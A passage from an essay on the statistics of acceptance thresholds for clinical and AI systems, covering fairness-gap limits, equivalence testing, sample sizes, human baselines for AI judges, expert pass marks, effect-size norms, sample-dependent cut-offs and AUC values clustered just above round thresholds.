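The limit of 0.05 is therefore much stricter for a hospital that compares five ethnic groups than for one that compares men with women. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' simulated dataset, the gap is 0.031 when groups are compared by race alone, but 0.059 between the highest and lowest of all 15 groups defined by race, sex, age or insurance. These groups overlap, so the table doesn't apply exactly, but the choice of comparison still determines whether the estimate exceeds the limit.

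In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a fairness audit on artificial patients, which let them choose where disparities existed. They built in no disparity between men and women, yet the AUC gap between them averaged 0.023 over three simulated samples, almost half of what RISED allows.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects all the common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. They suggest calculating the variance between the groups' results and subtracting the part due to sampling, which is the average of the squared standard errors. Suppose five groups have AUCs of 0.76, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83. The gap is 0.07, above RISED's limit. The variance is 0.00067, but with standard errors of 0.03, sampling alone would produce 0.0009. The corrected variance is negative, which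 Lum and colleagues treat as zero, so these results provide no evidence that the groups differ.

Confidence intervals don't automatically solve this. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance. None of the intervals from 1,000 repetitions contained the true value of zero. Bootstrapping adds a second round of sampling noise, so they had to adjust their correction to account for it. The problem is probably smaller in RISED, which compares fewer groups and uses a type of bootstrap that partly allows for bias.

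Gaps that arise by chance tend to be larger in small groups. RISED excludes groups of fewer than 30 patients from the verdict, but the precision of an AUC depends heavily on how many patients have the disease. If 7.5% have it, a group of 30 contains about two such patients. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.84 in that group has a standard error of about 0.18, more than three times the gap that RISED allows. A minimum number of patients with the disease would be more useful than a minimum group size.

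More data reduce chance gaps in AUC between groups, but even an ideal model can have a real gap. In van Dalen's simulations, a perfect score has an AUC of 0.83 when risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 0.72 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, because people with similar risks are harder to rank. If those were two patient groups, their AUCs would differ by 0.11 even though every patient received the correct risk.

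This matters especially for age. Within a narrow age band, a model can't use age to tell patients apart, and risks may vary more in some bands than in others. The gap could still reflect a real fault, such as missing information about older patients, but its size alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly finds that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities between populations.

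### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups do not differ. A small study often fails to reject that assumption even when the groups do differ, so a result that is "not significant" is weak evidence of equality. Roy and colleagues found an average gap of 0.113 in error rates between age groups, and the gap was not significant for any of their 16 artificial diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease. By their formula, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more.

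Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption of no difference. Like a non-inferiority trial, it tests whether the data rule out a difference as large as a chosen margin, but in both directions. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. If each test has a 5% error rate, the groups count as equivalent when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

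Suppose a model flags 42% of men and 40% of women, and the equivalence margin is ±5 percentage points. With 500 people in each group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 7 points. The difference is not significant, but the evaluator can't call the groups equivalent either. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The groups are now equivalent within the margin, although an ordinary test would find a significant difference.

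RISED applies the same reasoning in one direction, since flip rates and gaps can only be too large. A system passes only if the data show that it is within the limit, so a small test usually leads to an inconclusive verdict instead of a pass. But the hypotheses are easy to confuse. In their appendix, Bellibatlu and colleagues test whether too many decisions flip when the same facts are recorded differently. They give the null hypothesis as a flip rate of at least 5% and report a p-value below 0.001. Rejecting that hypothesis would mean a pass, but they correctly report a failure, because the interval runs from 5.8% to 7.0%. They seem to have written the null hypothesis the wrong way round.

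Testing more patients usually resolves an inconclusive verdict. But if a system's true value is exactly at the limit, about 95% of intervals will contain the limit however many patients the evaluator tests. In that case the evaluator has to decide what to do without a clear verdict.

An inconclusive category also guards against verdicts that change for trivial reasons. Zhang and Chu kept models, records and operating thresholds fixed and changed only the numerical settings, such as how precisely the computer stored and multiplied numbers. They applied a limit of 0.05 to gaps between groups. With lower-precision settings like those companies use to save money, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose intervals contained the limit changed, compared with none of the other 43. They made this comparison after seeing the results and found an exception at a different operating threshold.

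A model can meet a limit on gaps between groups without becoming fairer. In one of Zhang and Chu's cases, a language model classified people as employed or not, a task in which a model that classified everyone as employed would have no gap. Under a low-precision setting, the share it classified as employed rose from 45% to 54% and the gap between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, which turned a failure into a pass. When Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the gap under the low-precision setting was 0.054 and the model failed again.

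### How many patients does a clear verdict take?

Bellibatlu and colleagues say that about 1,500 patients are enough to detect a deviation of 0.01 from a flip rate of 0.05 with 80% power. The simple formula for a proportion gives a larger number:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is 0.05, d is 0.01, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula gives about 2,900 patients for a one-sided test at the 5% level (z₁ = 1.645) and about 3,700 for a two-sided test (z₁ = 1.96). RISED's rule uses 95% intervals, so the larger figure applies. With 1,500 patients, the chance of a clear verdict would be about 43% instead of 80%.

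The formula may overstate how many patients RISED needs, because it assumes one flip or no flip per patient. RISED averages the flip rate over several ways of changing the records, which reduces random variation. In the simulated dataset, the published interval is only a little over half as wide as the formula implies. That width suggests about 1,200 patients might be enough. So 1,500 could be adequate for that dataset and those changes, but it doesn't follow from the formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues cite, and it may be too few elsewhere.

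Ali and colleagues use a formula that leaves out power. It gives the number of cases at which the margin of error equals the distance between the two limits, which is 196 for a distance of 5 points and a proportion of 0.85. With that many cases, if a system's true value is exactly 5 points better than a limit, its interval will clear the limit only about half the time. Achieving 80% power would take about 400 cases.

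In the pilot by Ali and colleagues, a system for checking credit memos had to find more than 75% of the relevant policy requirements before the bank would use it at all, and more than 80% before the bank would use it without restrictions. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80%, which allowed only restricted use, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 95%. The bank had not recorded the sample size, but with 196 cases, Gemini's 95% interval would run from about 74% to 86%, which includes both thresholds. Ali and colleagues say the bank should grade more cases before reaching a verdict when this happens.

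### Passing several gates at once

RISED approves a system only if it passes all eight gates. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each gate, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all eight is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about a third of good systems would be rejected. To raise the overall chance to 95%, the chance of passing each gate would need to be 99.4%. In practice the results are likely to be related, which would usually raise the overall chance from 66% toward 95%.

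Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when there are many tests. In RISED, this makes a false "fail" less likely. But a good system whose interval contains a limit still gets an inconclusive verdict and isn't approved.

Extra gates do not make wrong approvals more likely. If a system is truly on the wrong side of one limit, and the interval is accurate, it has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that gate, and its chance of passing all the gates can't be higher. Extra gates mainly make good systems more likely to fail, so each is worth adding only if it can detect a harmful fault that the others miss. Without the four gates whose limits have no published basis, the chance in the example would be 81%.

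Ali and colleagues also require a system to pass every gate, since a bank shouldn't let good citations make up for missed regulatory requirements. They acknowledge that each added metric leads to more rejections, and recommend setting gates only for metrics that correspond to a material harm. They expect banks to have to reverse fewer approvals with this approach than with a weighted average, but they have not tested that yet.

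### Trying other limits

Evaluators can also vary a limit and see when the verdict changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for their simulated dataset, where the model had too many flips from differences in recording at limits from 0.025 to 0.05 but passed at 0.075 and 0.10. The interval of 0.058 to 0.070 already implies these verdicts, since the result is inconclusive only for limits between those two values. The verdict therefore depends on whether a hospital tolerates 5 or 7.5 flips per 100 patients.

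The test for threshold flips used limits from 5% to 15% and found a failure throughout. This doesn't show that the result is robust, because the ideal model with evenly spread risks would also fail throughout this range. A range extending to 40% would have included the ideal model's score, and the simulated dataset would have passed at any limit above 21.7%.

Other verdicts are less sensitive to the threshold. If RISED allowed an AUC gap of 0.10 instead of 0.05, all four health datasets that fail the subgroup test would still fail, because the lower ends of their intervals range from 0.110 to 0.248. Disagreement over the exact limit therefore can't explain those failures, but small groups or different ranges of risk might. In a dataset from a 2024 US health survey, for example, the gap falls from 0.328 to 0.221 when Bellibatlu and colleagues leave out groups of fewer than 30 people, but it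 remains far above either limit.

### Failure as a reason to look closer

Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a failure as a starting point for investigation. A limit unsuitable for approving systems can still be useful for this purpose, because a false alarm takes only some of the evaluator's time. When a model fails, they recommend plotting the distribution of its scores to see whether many patients have intermediate risks. If so, the evaluator can ask whether better information would separate them.

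The investigation would be useful in one dataset. The model predicting heart disease from the 2024 edition of a US telephone survey had a flip rate of 64.2%. The survey had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, two of the strongest predictors. A hospital that discovered such a loss could try to restore the missing information.

Comparing models on the same patients also avoids some of the problems with fixed limits. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested three types of model on the simulated dataset, with AUCs between 0.955 and 0.963. When they altered the records, the models' average flip rates were 6.4%, 2.7% and 1.9%. A hospital choosing among them would learn of a difference that the AUCs did not show, without needing to know whether 5% is the right limit.

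RISED's software also reports flips over a narrower range of operating thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.70, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call clinically realistic. This answers part of the objection, because the simulated dataset exceeds 10% only at thresholds of 0.25 or below and 0.80 or above, so it would pass on this range. But the ideal model with evenly spread risks would still flip 20% of decisions and fail.

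It would be better to base the range on the harms of each kind of error, as with a decision curve. If doctors would consider thresholds from 5% to 20% for a biopsy, an evaluator can report how many patients have predicted risks in that range. A hospital may want to offer these patients a longer conversation, but a large number of them is no reason to reject the model.

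## Which observations can show where acceptable performance begins?

Imaginary models can show that a default threshold is bad, but not what should replace it. To recalibrate an acceptance threshold with data, an evaluator has to relate the metric's values to something outside it, such as how well people do the same job, which systems already work, what experts consider sufficient, or what later happened to patients. Each connection also requires a judgement, for example about how far below the human level a system may fall.

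### Human performance as the baseline

Researchers have worked out this approach in some detail for AI judges. They ask whether the labels would get worse if an AI judge replaced one of the human annotators, rather than whether kappa exceeds 0.61.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. They leave out one person at a time and measure how often the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the person left out does, and how often the reverse happens. The judge beats that person if its rate falls short of the person's by significantly less than a permitted margin. It passes the test if it beats at least half the people.

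The slack reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge does worse than the absent person on 20, better on 15 and equally well on 65. Its shortfall is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true shortfall is below about 15 points. The judge beats an expert, for whom the slack is 20 points, but the same result would not beat a crowd-worker. (This leaves out a correction for testing several people.)

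The choice of slack also affected verdicts on real data. Four experts had rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, and GPT-4o, now an old model, beat three of them with a slack of 0.2. When Calderon and colleagues tried a slack of 0.1 on samples of these ratings, GPT-4o failed however many items they used. Their scheme gives judges the most slack when they are compared with the most expert people. That makes sense in terms of labeling costs, but a wrong label often does the most harm in tasks that need experts.

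*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two panels. The judge passes if there is 95% confidence that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by no more than 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. If people agree more closely, with an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel needs 0.89.

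Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed with their standard prompt. Every judge passed for a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed for a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

A human baseline is of little use when the people barely agree. Suppose their alpha is 0.10. With a judge that labels at random on the panel, only one of the three pairs has any real agreement, so alpha falls to about a third of that, or 0.03. The test allows alpha to fall by 0.09 (10% of 0.90), to 0.01, so the random judge passes. Omar and colleagues found the same in simulations and recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Those simulations are better support for the cutoff than the label "fair", which they give this level, as Landis and Koch did for kappa.

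People can also agree on a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always returns the majority vote achieves the best possible score on their measure, so a judge that corrected the majority's mistakes would score lower.

How well AI judges compare with people also depends on how agreement is measured. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of AI judges to score conversations between simulated patients and health assistants from 1 to 5. The panel and the clinicians were within one point of each other in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on what they were scoring. Two clinicians were that close about as often, or less often. But a panel that gave every conversation a 4 would be within one point of any clinician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. If clinicians rarely give low scores, matching their level of agreement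 doesn't show that the panel can recognise a dangerous conversation.

### Systems and cases of known quality

An evaluator who already knows which systems are good can look for a threshold that separates them from the bad ones. Omar and colleagues chose their 10% slack this way, using simulated annotators. Each gave random labels on a share of the items, ranging from 10% to 50% for both people and judges, and true labels on the rest. With 200 items and a slack of 10%, judges more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time.

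These rates depend on the number of items. Suppose people label at random 40% of the time and the judge 50% of the time. Agreement beyond chance is then about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between two people and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between a person and the judge. Alpha is about 0.36 for the human panel and 0.32 for the mixed one. This drop of 0.04 is smaller than the slack of 0.064, so with enough items the judge would pass even though it is worse than the people.

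Omar and colleagues could also check the slack on real data, because one of their image datasets comes with correct labels. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Few evaluators have so many systems of known quality. If a hospital trusts three systems that score 88, 90 and 93, and has withdrawn three that scored 60, 65 and 70, any threshold from 71 to 88 separates them. The choice within that range still depends on whether it would be worse to pass a bad system or fail a good one.

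Cases of known quality are easier to produce, because evaluators can plant faults in sound ones. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) used this method to test a framework that checks an AI assistant's proposed actions, such as referring a patient to a nursing home, before hospital software carries them out. They planted five kinds of fault, each in 200 proposals, and counted a fault as caught only if the relevant check responded to the altered proposal and not to the original. The framework caught 91.1% of the faults overall. It caught 99% or 100% of each of four kinds, but 56.5% of missing prerequisites, partly because the originals also lacked a required document.

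The overall detection rate depends on the mix of faults. If 60% of faults in practice were missing prerequisites, and the rates for each kind stayed the same, the framework would catch about 74%. A hospital that required 90% would then reject a system it had accepted on the test. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the rules the framework checks, so the test gives little evidence of how well it catches other faults. They plan to develop another set of faults from incident reports.

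An evaluation also needs sound cases, because a checker that objects to everything will catch every error. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT one sound set of chemistry results and five with a planted deviation. It detected three of the five when asked for a routine evaluation, and the other two after a message that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. That hint would have been correct in all five cases. ChatGPT also raised speculative concerns about the sound results, though it still calculated the yield correctly.

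Lavinda presents this as a demonstration of the method, and it is too small to set a threshold. Detecting three of five errors gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 95% for the detection rate, and one sound case can't give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. Lavinda's distinction between detecting and repairing an error is still useful. In one case, ChatGPT recognised that the units were wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on them, which would count as a success if the threshold covered only detection.

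### Grading against a reference system

The industry consortium MLCommons uses a reference system in AILuminate, a safety benchmark it released in December 2024. The benchmark sends chatbots thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and AI judges decide which answers violate its standard. The reference combines the safer results of two openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. A chatbot is rated "very good" if its violation rate is less than 0.5 times the reference's, "good" if it is 0.5 to 1.5 times as high, "fair" if it is up to 3 times as high, and "poor" above that. The top grade, "excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1%. In the first results, GPT-4o was rated good and OLMo, a research model, was rated poor.

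If the reference violates the standard in 2% of answers, a "good" chatbot does so in 1% to 3%. Existing small models reached this grade, which shows that it is achievable but not that 3% is acceptable for a chatbot that teenagers use. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, an unchanged chatbot could drop a grade.

Comparing systems on the same prompts removes some differences in difficulty, but not the effect of judging errors. Suppose the true violation rates are 2% for the reference and 0.5% for a chatbot, which should therefore rate "very good". If the judges wrongly flag 1% of safe answers and catch every real violation, the measured rates are about 3% and 1.5%. The ratio of the chatbot's rate to the reference's rises from 0.25 to about 0.5, the boundary between "very good" and "good". Even a perfectly safe chatbot would have a measured rate of 1% and could not rate "excellent".

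### Experts who set a pass mark

Examination boards often set pass marks with the Angoff method. Each expert on a panel pictures a candidate who is only just competent and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these chances, averaged over the experts. If the average estimates for four questions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the pass mark is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%.

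Developers have applied pass marks from human exams to AI. Candidates for the US medical licensing exam have needed to answer roughly 60% of questions correctly to pass, a standard that panels of doctors help to set. In 2022, Google researchers reported that their model Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of a set of questions in the style of that exam. The pass mark was meant for people who have also been through medical school and supervised work with patients, so the exam doesn't have to cover everything a doctor needs.

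Vatanparvar and colleagues found failures that such an exam could easily miss. In 1,200 simulated conversations, the pass rate for triage (working out how urgently a patient needs care) ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Assistants often booked an appointment or handled another administrative request without first asking about symptoms.

A panel could instead picture a barely acceptable AI system. But few experts have seen enough systems to know what one looks like. A system may also get hard questions right while failing easy ones, so two systems with the same total score could differ greatly in safety.

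In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort real candidates into competent and not competent without looking at their scores, then find the score that best separates the groups. In *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold*, Song, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to set a threshold for a good score on a quality-of-life measure that Australian care homes have had to use since 2023. The measure has six questions and is scored from 0 to 24. The ratings used to group the scores came from care home residents, or relatives answering for them.

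Of the 316 residents, 160 rated both their health and their quality of life as good or better. Song and colleagues tried each possible cut-off and chose 18, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the "good" group, 121 of 160 residents (76%) scored at least 18, and 122 of the other 156 (78%) scored lower.

These figures depend on whom the "good" group is compared with. Of the other 156 residents, 74 rated both health and quality of life as fair or poor, and 82 gave mixed ratings. Without those 82, specificity would be 66 of 74, or 89%, but the cut-off would look more reliable only because the hardest cases to classify were missing.

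The best cut-off also depends on how "good" is defined. It rose to 19 when Song and colleagues required quality of life to be at least "very good" but kept the same requirement for health. The Australian government's guide to the measure also starts its "good" band at 19 and puts 18 in the "moderate" band. Song and colleagues describe their cut-off as preliminary because they have not yet tested it on an independent sample.

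### The smallest change that matters

Researchers who measure symptoms with questionnaires have long disagreed about a related threshold, the smallest change in score that matters to patients. Anchor-based methods compare the score with a separate judgement. For example, researchers ask patients whether they feel better and calculate the average change in score among those who say "a little better". Distribution-based methods use only the spread of the scores or their measurement error.

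The best-known distribution-based rule sets the smallest important change at half a standard deviation. In a 2003 review of 38 studies, the psychologist Geoffrey Norman and colleagues found that most estimates of that change were close to this value, with an average of 0.495 standard deviations. They suggested that this might reflect a general limit on how small a difference people can detect. The rule is convenient because researchers can apply it without asking patients more questions.

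But the standard deviation depends on who takes part, which is also a problem for Cohen's d. The rule requires a change of 6 points in a group with a standard deviation of 12 but only 3 points in a group with a standard deviation of 6, even if patients in both groups feel a little better after gaining 4 points.

Half a standard deviation is also close to the measurement error of many questionnaires. The standard error of one person's score equals half a standard deviation when reliability is 0.75, and the care home measure has a reliability of 0.70 to 0.77. The rule may therefore help identify changes that could be noise, but a change larger than the noise may still not matter to the patient.

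Anchors can also be unreliable, because patients asked how much they have improved over six months may not remember how they felt at the start and may answer according to how they feel now. In its 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes, the FDA still prefers anchors and accepts distribution-based methods only as supporting evidence. This seems right, because even a poor anchor, unlike the spread of scores, is evidence about what patients value.

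### Effect-size labels for each field

Some psychologists have tried to recalibrate Cohen's labels for effect sizes with data from their own fields. They collect published effect sizes and usually call the 25th percentile small, the median medium and the 75th percentile large. Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, report the values from two such attempts. Gignac and Szodorai proposed correlations of 0.11, 0.19 and 0.29 for research on differences between individuals, and Lovakov and Agadullina proposed 0.12, 0.24 and 0.41 for social psychology.

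The percentiles depend on how researchers collect the results. Weinerová, Szűcs and Ioannidis (2022), in *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, gathered 12,412 correlations by hand and another 31,157 with a program that read the text of articles but not their tables. The program's correlations were much larger, probably because authors tend to discuss their strongest results in the text. Weinerová and colleagues also cite a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz of studies with and without preregistration, which means that the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. A correlation of 0.30, which is medium by Cohen's definition, gets three different labels under these norms:

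| Norms | Small | Medium | Large | Label for 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Szodorai | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 | large |
| Lovakov and Agadullina | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.41 | medium |
| Weinerová and colleagues, by hand | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | medium |
| Weinerová and colleagues, by program | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.52 | small |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, not preregistered | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.62 | small |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, preregistered | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.41 | medium |

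Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie (2021), in *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*, reject judging an effect's magnitude by comparing it with others in its field. They argue that an effect can be larger than most in its field without being important, and that journals' preference for significant results inflates the norms.

One of their examples is research on aspirin and deaths from heart attacks, where the correlation was only 0.02 but many lives were saved. A treatment that reduced deaths from 4 to 2 per 1,000 people would have about that correlation. They contrast this with a reading programme for schools in poor areas. Its effect was very large by the usual labels, but academic performance did not meaningfully improve, and the programme ended after an independent study found that its pupils were doing worse than a comparison group.

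Glaser and colleagues offer software that adjusts the norms for publication bias. In their example of 182 effects from studies of the hormone oxytocin, the adjustment lowers the value for a "large" effect from 0.50 to 0.39. Since no method is standard, they recommend trying several. They also suggest that researchers report a percentile instead of a label, for example that an effect was larger than 34% of those in its field.

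This reasonably answers the complaint about inflated norms, but not the complaint about importance. Glaser and colleagues largely concede the second complaint, writing that a position among earlier results is "by no means a complete interpretation" of a study. Their norms are more useful for planning. A researcher who expects an effect of 0.5 might recruit 27 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.4, the chance is only 65%.

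More specific norms also rest on fewer studies. In the oxytocin data, the "medium" effect is 0.05 for anorexia, based on six effects, and 1.22 for bipolar disorder, based on five. People who rank an AI model against published models must also choose between a broad comparison and a small one. Either way, a model could be in the top quarter of its field and still be unsafe if most of the others are unsafe too.

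### Why the best cut-off moves from one sample to the next

The most direct evidence for a threshold is what happens after people start using a system. An evaluator could record each system's score, wait for outcomes, and then find the score that best separates systems that caused harm from those that did not. Cardiologists have used a similar method with patients for decades, and their experience shows how it can go wrong.

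Doctors measure how much oxygen a heart-failure patient can take up during hard exercise. A level below 14 millilitres per kilogram per minute has long been a criterion for a heart transplant, with a limit of 12 for patients on beta-blockers. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 33 studies that had tested such a threshold. In the 18 studies that found a significant threshold, its value ranged from 10 to 18 and closely followed the average uptake of the study's patients (a correlation of 0.86). Thresholds for two other measures of heart failure also followed the patients' average, with correlations of 0.90 for ejection fraction and 0.86 for the hormone BNP.

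The 15 studies without a significant result tested thresholds about three times as far from their patients' average as the other studies did, but they did not have fewer patients or deaths. Many used the established value of 14, which was less likely to give a significant result than the other values researchers tried.

Giannoni and colleagues then simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose evenly from almost zero to 15%, with no sudden step. The usual methods still found a "best" threshold every time. In repeat analyses of groups of 500 with different levels of risk, the threshold moved with the group's average (a correlation of 0.99).

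One common method makes the cut-off depend on the sample. It picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is where a patient's risk equals the average risk in the sample. If risk changes at a constant rate with the score, this is the average score. Suppose risk falls at a constant rate as scores rise, and patients' scores are spread evenly from 10 to 20 at one hospital and from 14 to 24 at another. The best cut-offs are then 15 and 19, so a patient with a score of 17 is low-risk at the first hospital and high-risk at the second, even though the patient's risk is the same. Song and colleagues used this method in the care homes, and their cut-off of 18 is one point above the median score of 17, so it could well be different in homes with healthier residents.

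The methods did detect a large step in risk when Giannoni and colleagues added one to the simulation. Evaluators should therefore plot outcomes against scores before looking for a cut-off. If the curve is smooth, no score is a natural boundary, and evaluators have to set the threshold based on the consequences of errors.

Giannoni and colleagues add that the score that best separates high-risk from low-risk patients differs from the score at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A transplant makes sense when the risk without it exceeds the risk with it. If drugs improve, fewer patients need a transplant, so the threshold should move even if oxygen uptake predicts death as well as before.

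Outcomes after deployment are also limited because rejected systems don't produce any. A hospital that accepts only systems scoring 80 or more may learn that some of them do harm, but it can't learn whether a system scoring 75 would have helped. Giannoni and colleagues recommend randomised trials of patients close to a suspected threshold. A hospital could similarly test a borderline system by using it on randomly chosen wards and keeping current practice on the others.

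### A protocol for recalibration

Wu and colleagues describe a procedure for adjusting a default threshold to local conditions. Their example is a confidence cut-off of 0.9, which they call a conservative starting default. If software interprets a clinical note with lower confidence, a staff member must check the interpretation. This is an operating threshold because it applies to individual cases, but the procedure also produces the data needed to set an acceptance threshold. The numbers below are invented.

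The hospital can start with the default threshold in shadow mode, running the software and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Suppose it does this for 400 notes.

**Independent clinicians can review a sample.** Wu and colleagues want reviewers who did not design the process and a sample with extra cases close to the cut-off, where a small change would alter the verdict. The reviewers' disagreements are worth keeping because they may show that the rule itself is unclear.

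| Confidence | Notes | Reviewed | Wrong among those reviewed | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 80 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Under 0.80 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

The last column scales the results up to all the notes in each row, because difficult cases make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. Among the reviewed notes, 17 of 180 interpretations are wrong (9%), but the estimate for all 400 is 19 wrong (5%).

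The choice of cut-off depends on how many needless checks a hospital would accept to prevent one error, and the reasons for it should be written down. At 0.90, staff check 120 notes, 103 of which have no errors, and 2 errors get through. At 0.85, they check 60 notes, 46 of which have no errors, and 5 errors get through. The lower cut-off therefore avoids 57 needless checks but lets through 3 more errors, or 19 checks avoided per extra error. A hospital that would do 30 needless checks to prevent one error should keep the default of 0.90, while one that would do only 10 should change to 0.85. Wu and colleagues leave this choice to the person responsible for the process and ask for stricter cut-offs when an action is risky or irreversible.

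The hospital should monitor the results after the software goes live. If staff start to override too many alerts, the hospital returns the cut-off to shadow mode until clinicians have reviewed a new sample.

The procedure should be repeated after a material change. Wu and colleagues count a new process, a new set of policies or a new AI model as material. A new model may assign 0.9 to interpretations that the old one would have scored at 0.8, so the table would no longer apply.

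To decide whether to accept the software at all, the hospital also needs a limit on the errors that get through. Suppose it allows errors in at most 1% of the interpretations that nobody checks. At a cut-off of 0.90, the estimate is 2 in 280, or 0.7%, but this result is inconclusive. Although the 40 reviewed notes in the top row contained no errors, the true error rate in that row could still be about 7%, or 14 of its 200 notes. Reviewing notes close to the cut-off helps the hospital choose between 0.85 and 0.90, but it reveals little about confident errors, which get through at either setting. To show that the error rate in the top row is below 1%, the hospital would need to review about 300 notes there and find no errors. Wu and colleagues suggest "a few hundred" cases for each process and unit, which they describe as a working minimum, not a validated sample size.

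No published study appears to have shown that people fare better under a recalibrated acceptance threshold than under the default it replaced. Wu and colleagues don't claim this benefit for their procedure. They have tried ClinGuard only on existing and synthetic records, and the trial they plan at Duke University is meant to measure the gains from the whole framework, so it would not isolate the effect of recalibration. A direct test would assign some hospital units to the default threshold and others to a locally chosen one. If the error counts in the example were accurate, the test would need about 2,400 notes under each threshold to have 80% power to detect the difference between 2 and 5 missed errors per 400 notes. It would need more if notes from the same unit tend to have similar errors.

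## What goes wrong when a starting value is treated as fixed?

Bellibatlu and colleagues tell users to recalibrate RISED's limits, but they judged all ten of their own datasets by the defaults, even those on credit and income. They took the repeated failures on threshold flips as confirmation that RISED works in any field. However, even an ideal model can fail that test, so the 10% limit may partly explain the failures. Other thresholds have been in use much longer, and there is more evidence of what happens when people stop questioning them.

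### Working towards the number

Once a number separates acceptable results from poor ones, researchers have a reason to aim for it. White and colleagues looked for signs of this in published AUCs. Their program searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 abstracts. About three in ten values were the ends of confidence intervals, and they analysed these separately. They plotted the rest in a histogram with bins 0.01 wide, leaving out values with only one decimal place, such as 0.8, because rounding would have created peaks there.

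If nobody aimed for particular values, the histogram should rise and fall smoothly. White and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to it and found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls below them, amounting to thousands of unexpected results.

Researchers can reach such a target by trying hundreds of combinations of predictors, removing patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, redefining the outcome, choosing the most favourable random split of the data, or rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Some may believe they are following standard practice.

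A model whose true performance is below the threshold can pass after a few attempts. Suppose the threshold is an AUC of 0.70, the model's true AUC is 0.68, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. A single analysis has about a 25% chance of giving a value above 0.70, and five independent analyses have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of giving at least one. Analyses of the same patients are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still rise with each attempt.

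Journals could produce the same pattern by rejecting papers with low AUCs. White and colleagues therefore looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and does not select papers for novelty or impact. The pattern was similar there, which suggests that authors are at least partly responsible. But some authors may not submit their weaker results to any journal. The pattern also remained when White and colleagues counted only the highest AUC in each abstract.

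The study can't show which models' results researchers inflated, or by how much. Nobody knows exactly what the histogram would look like without such practices, and the abstracts may contain only the best results from each paper. The histogram also had an unexpected excess at 0.57 and a shortfall at 0.55, although no common label begins at either value. White and colleagues suggest that some researchers avoid values that look too close to chance. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

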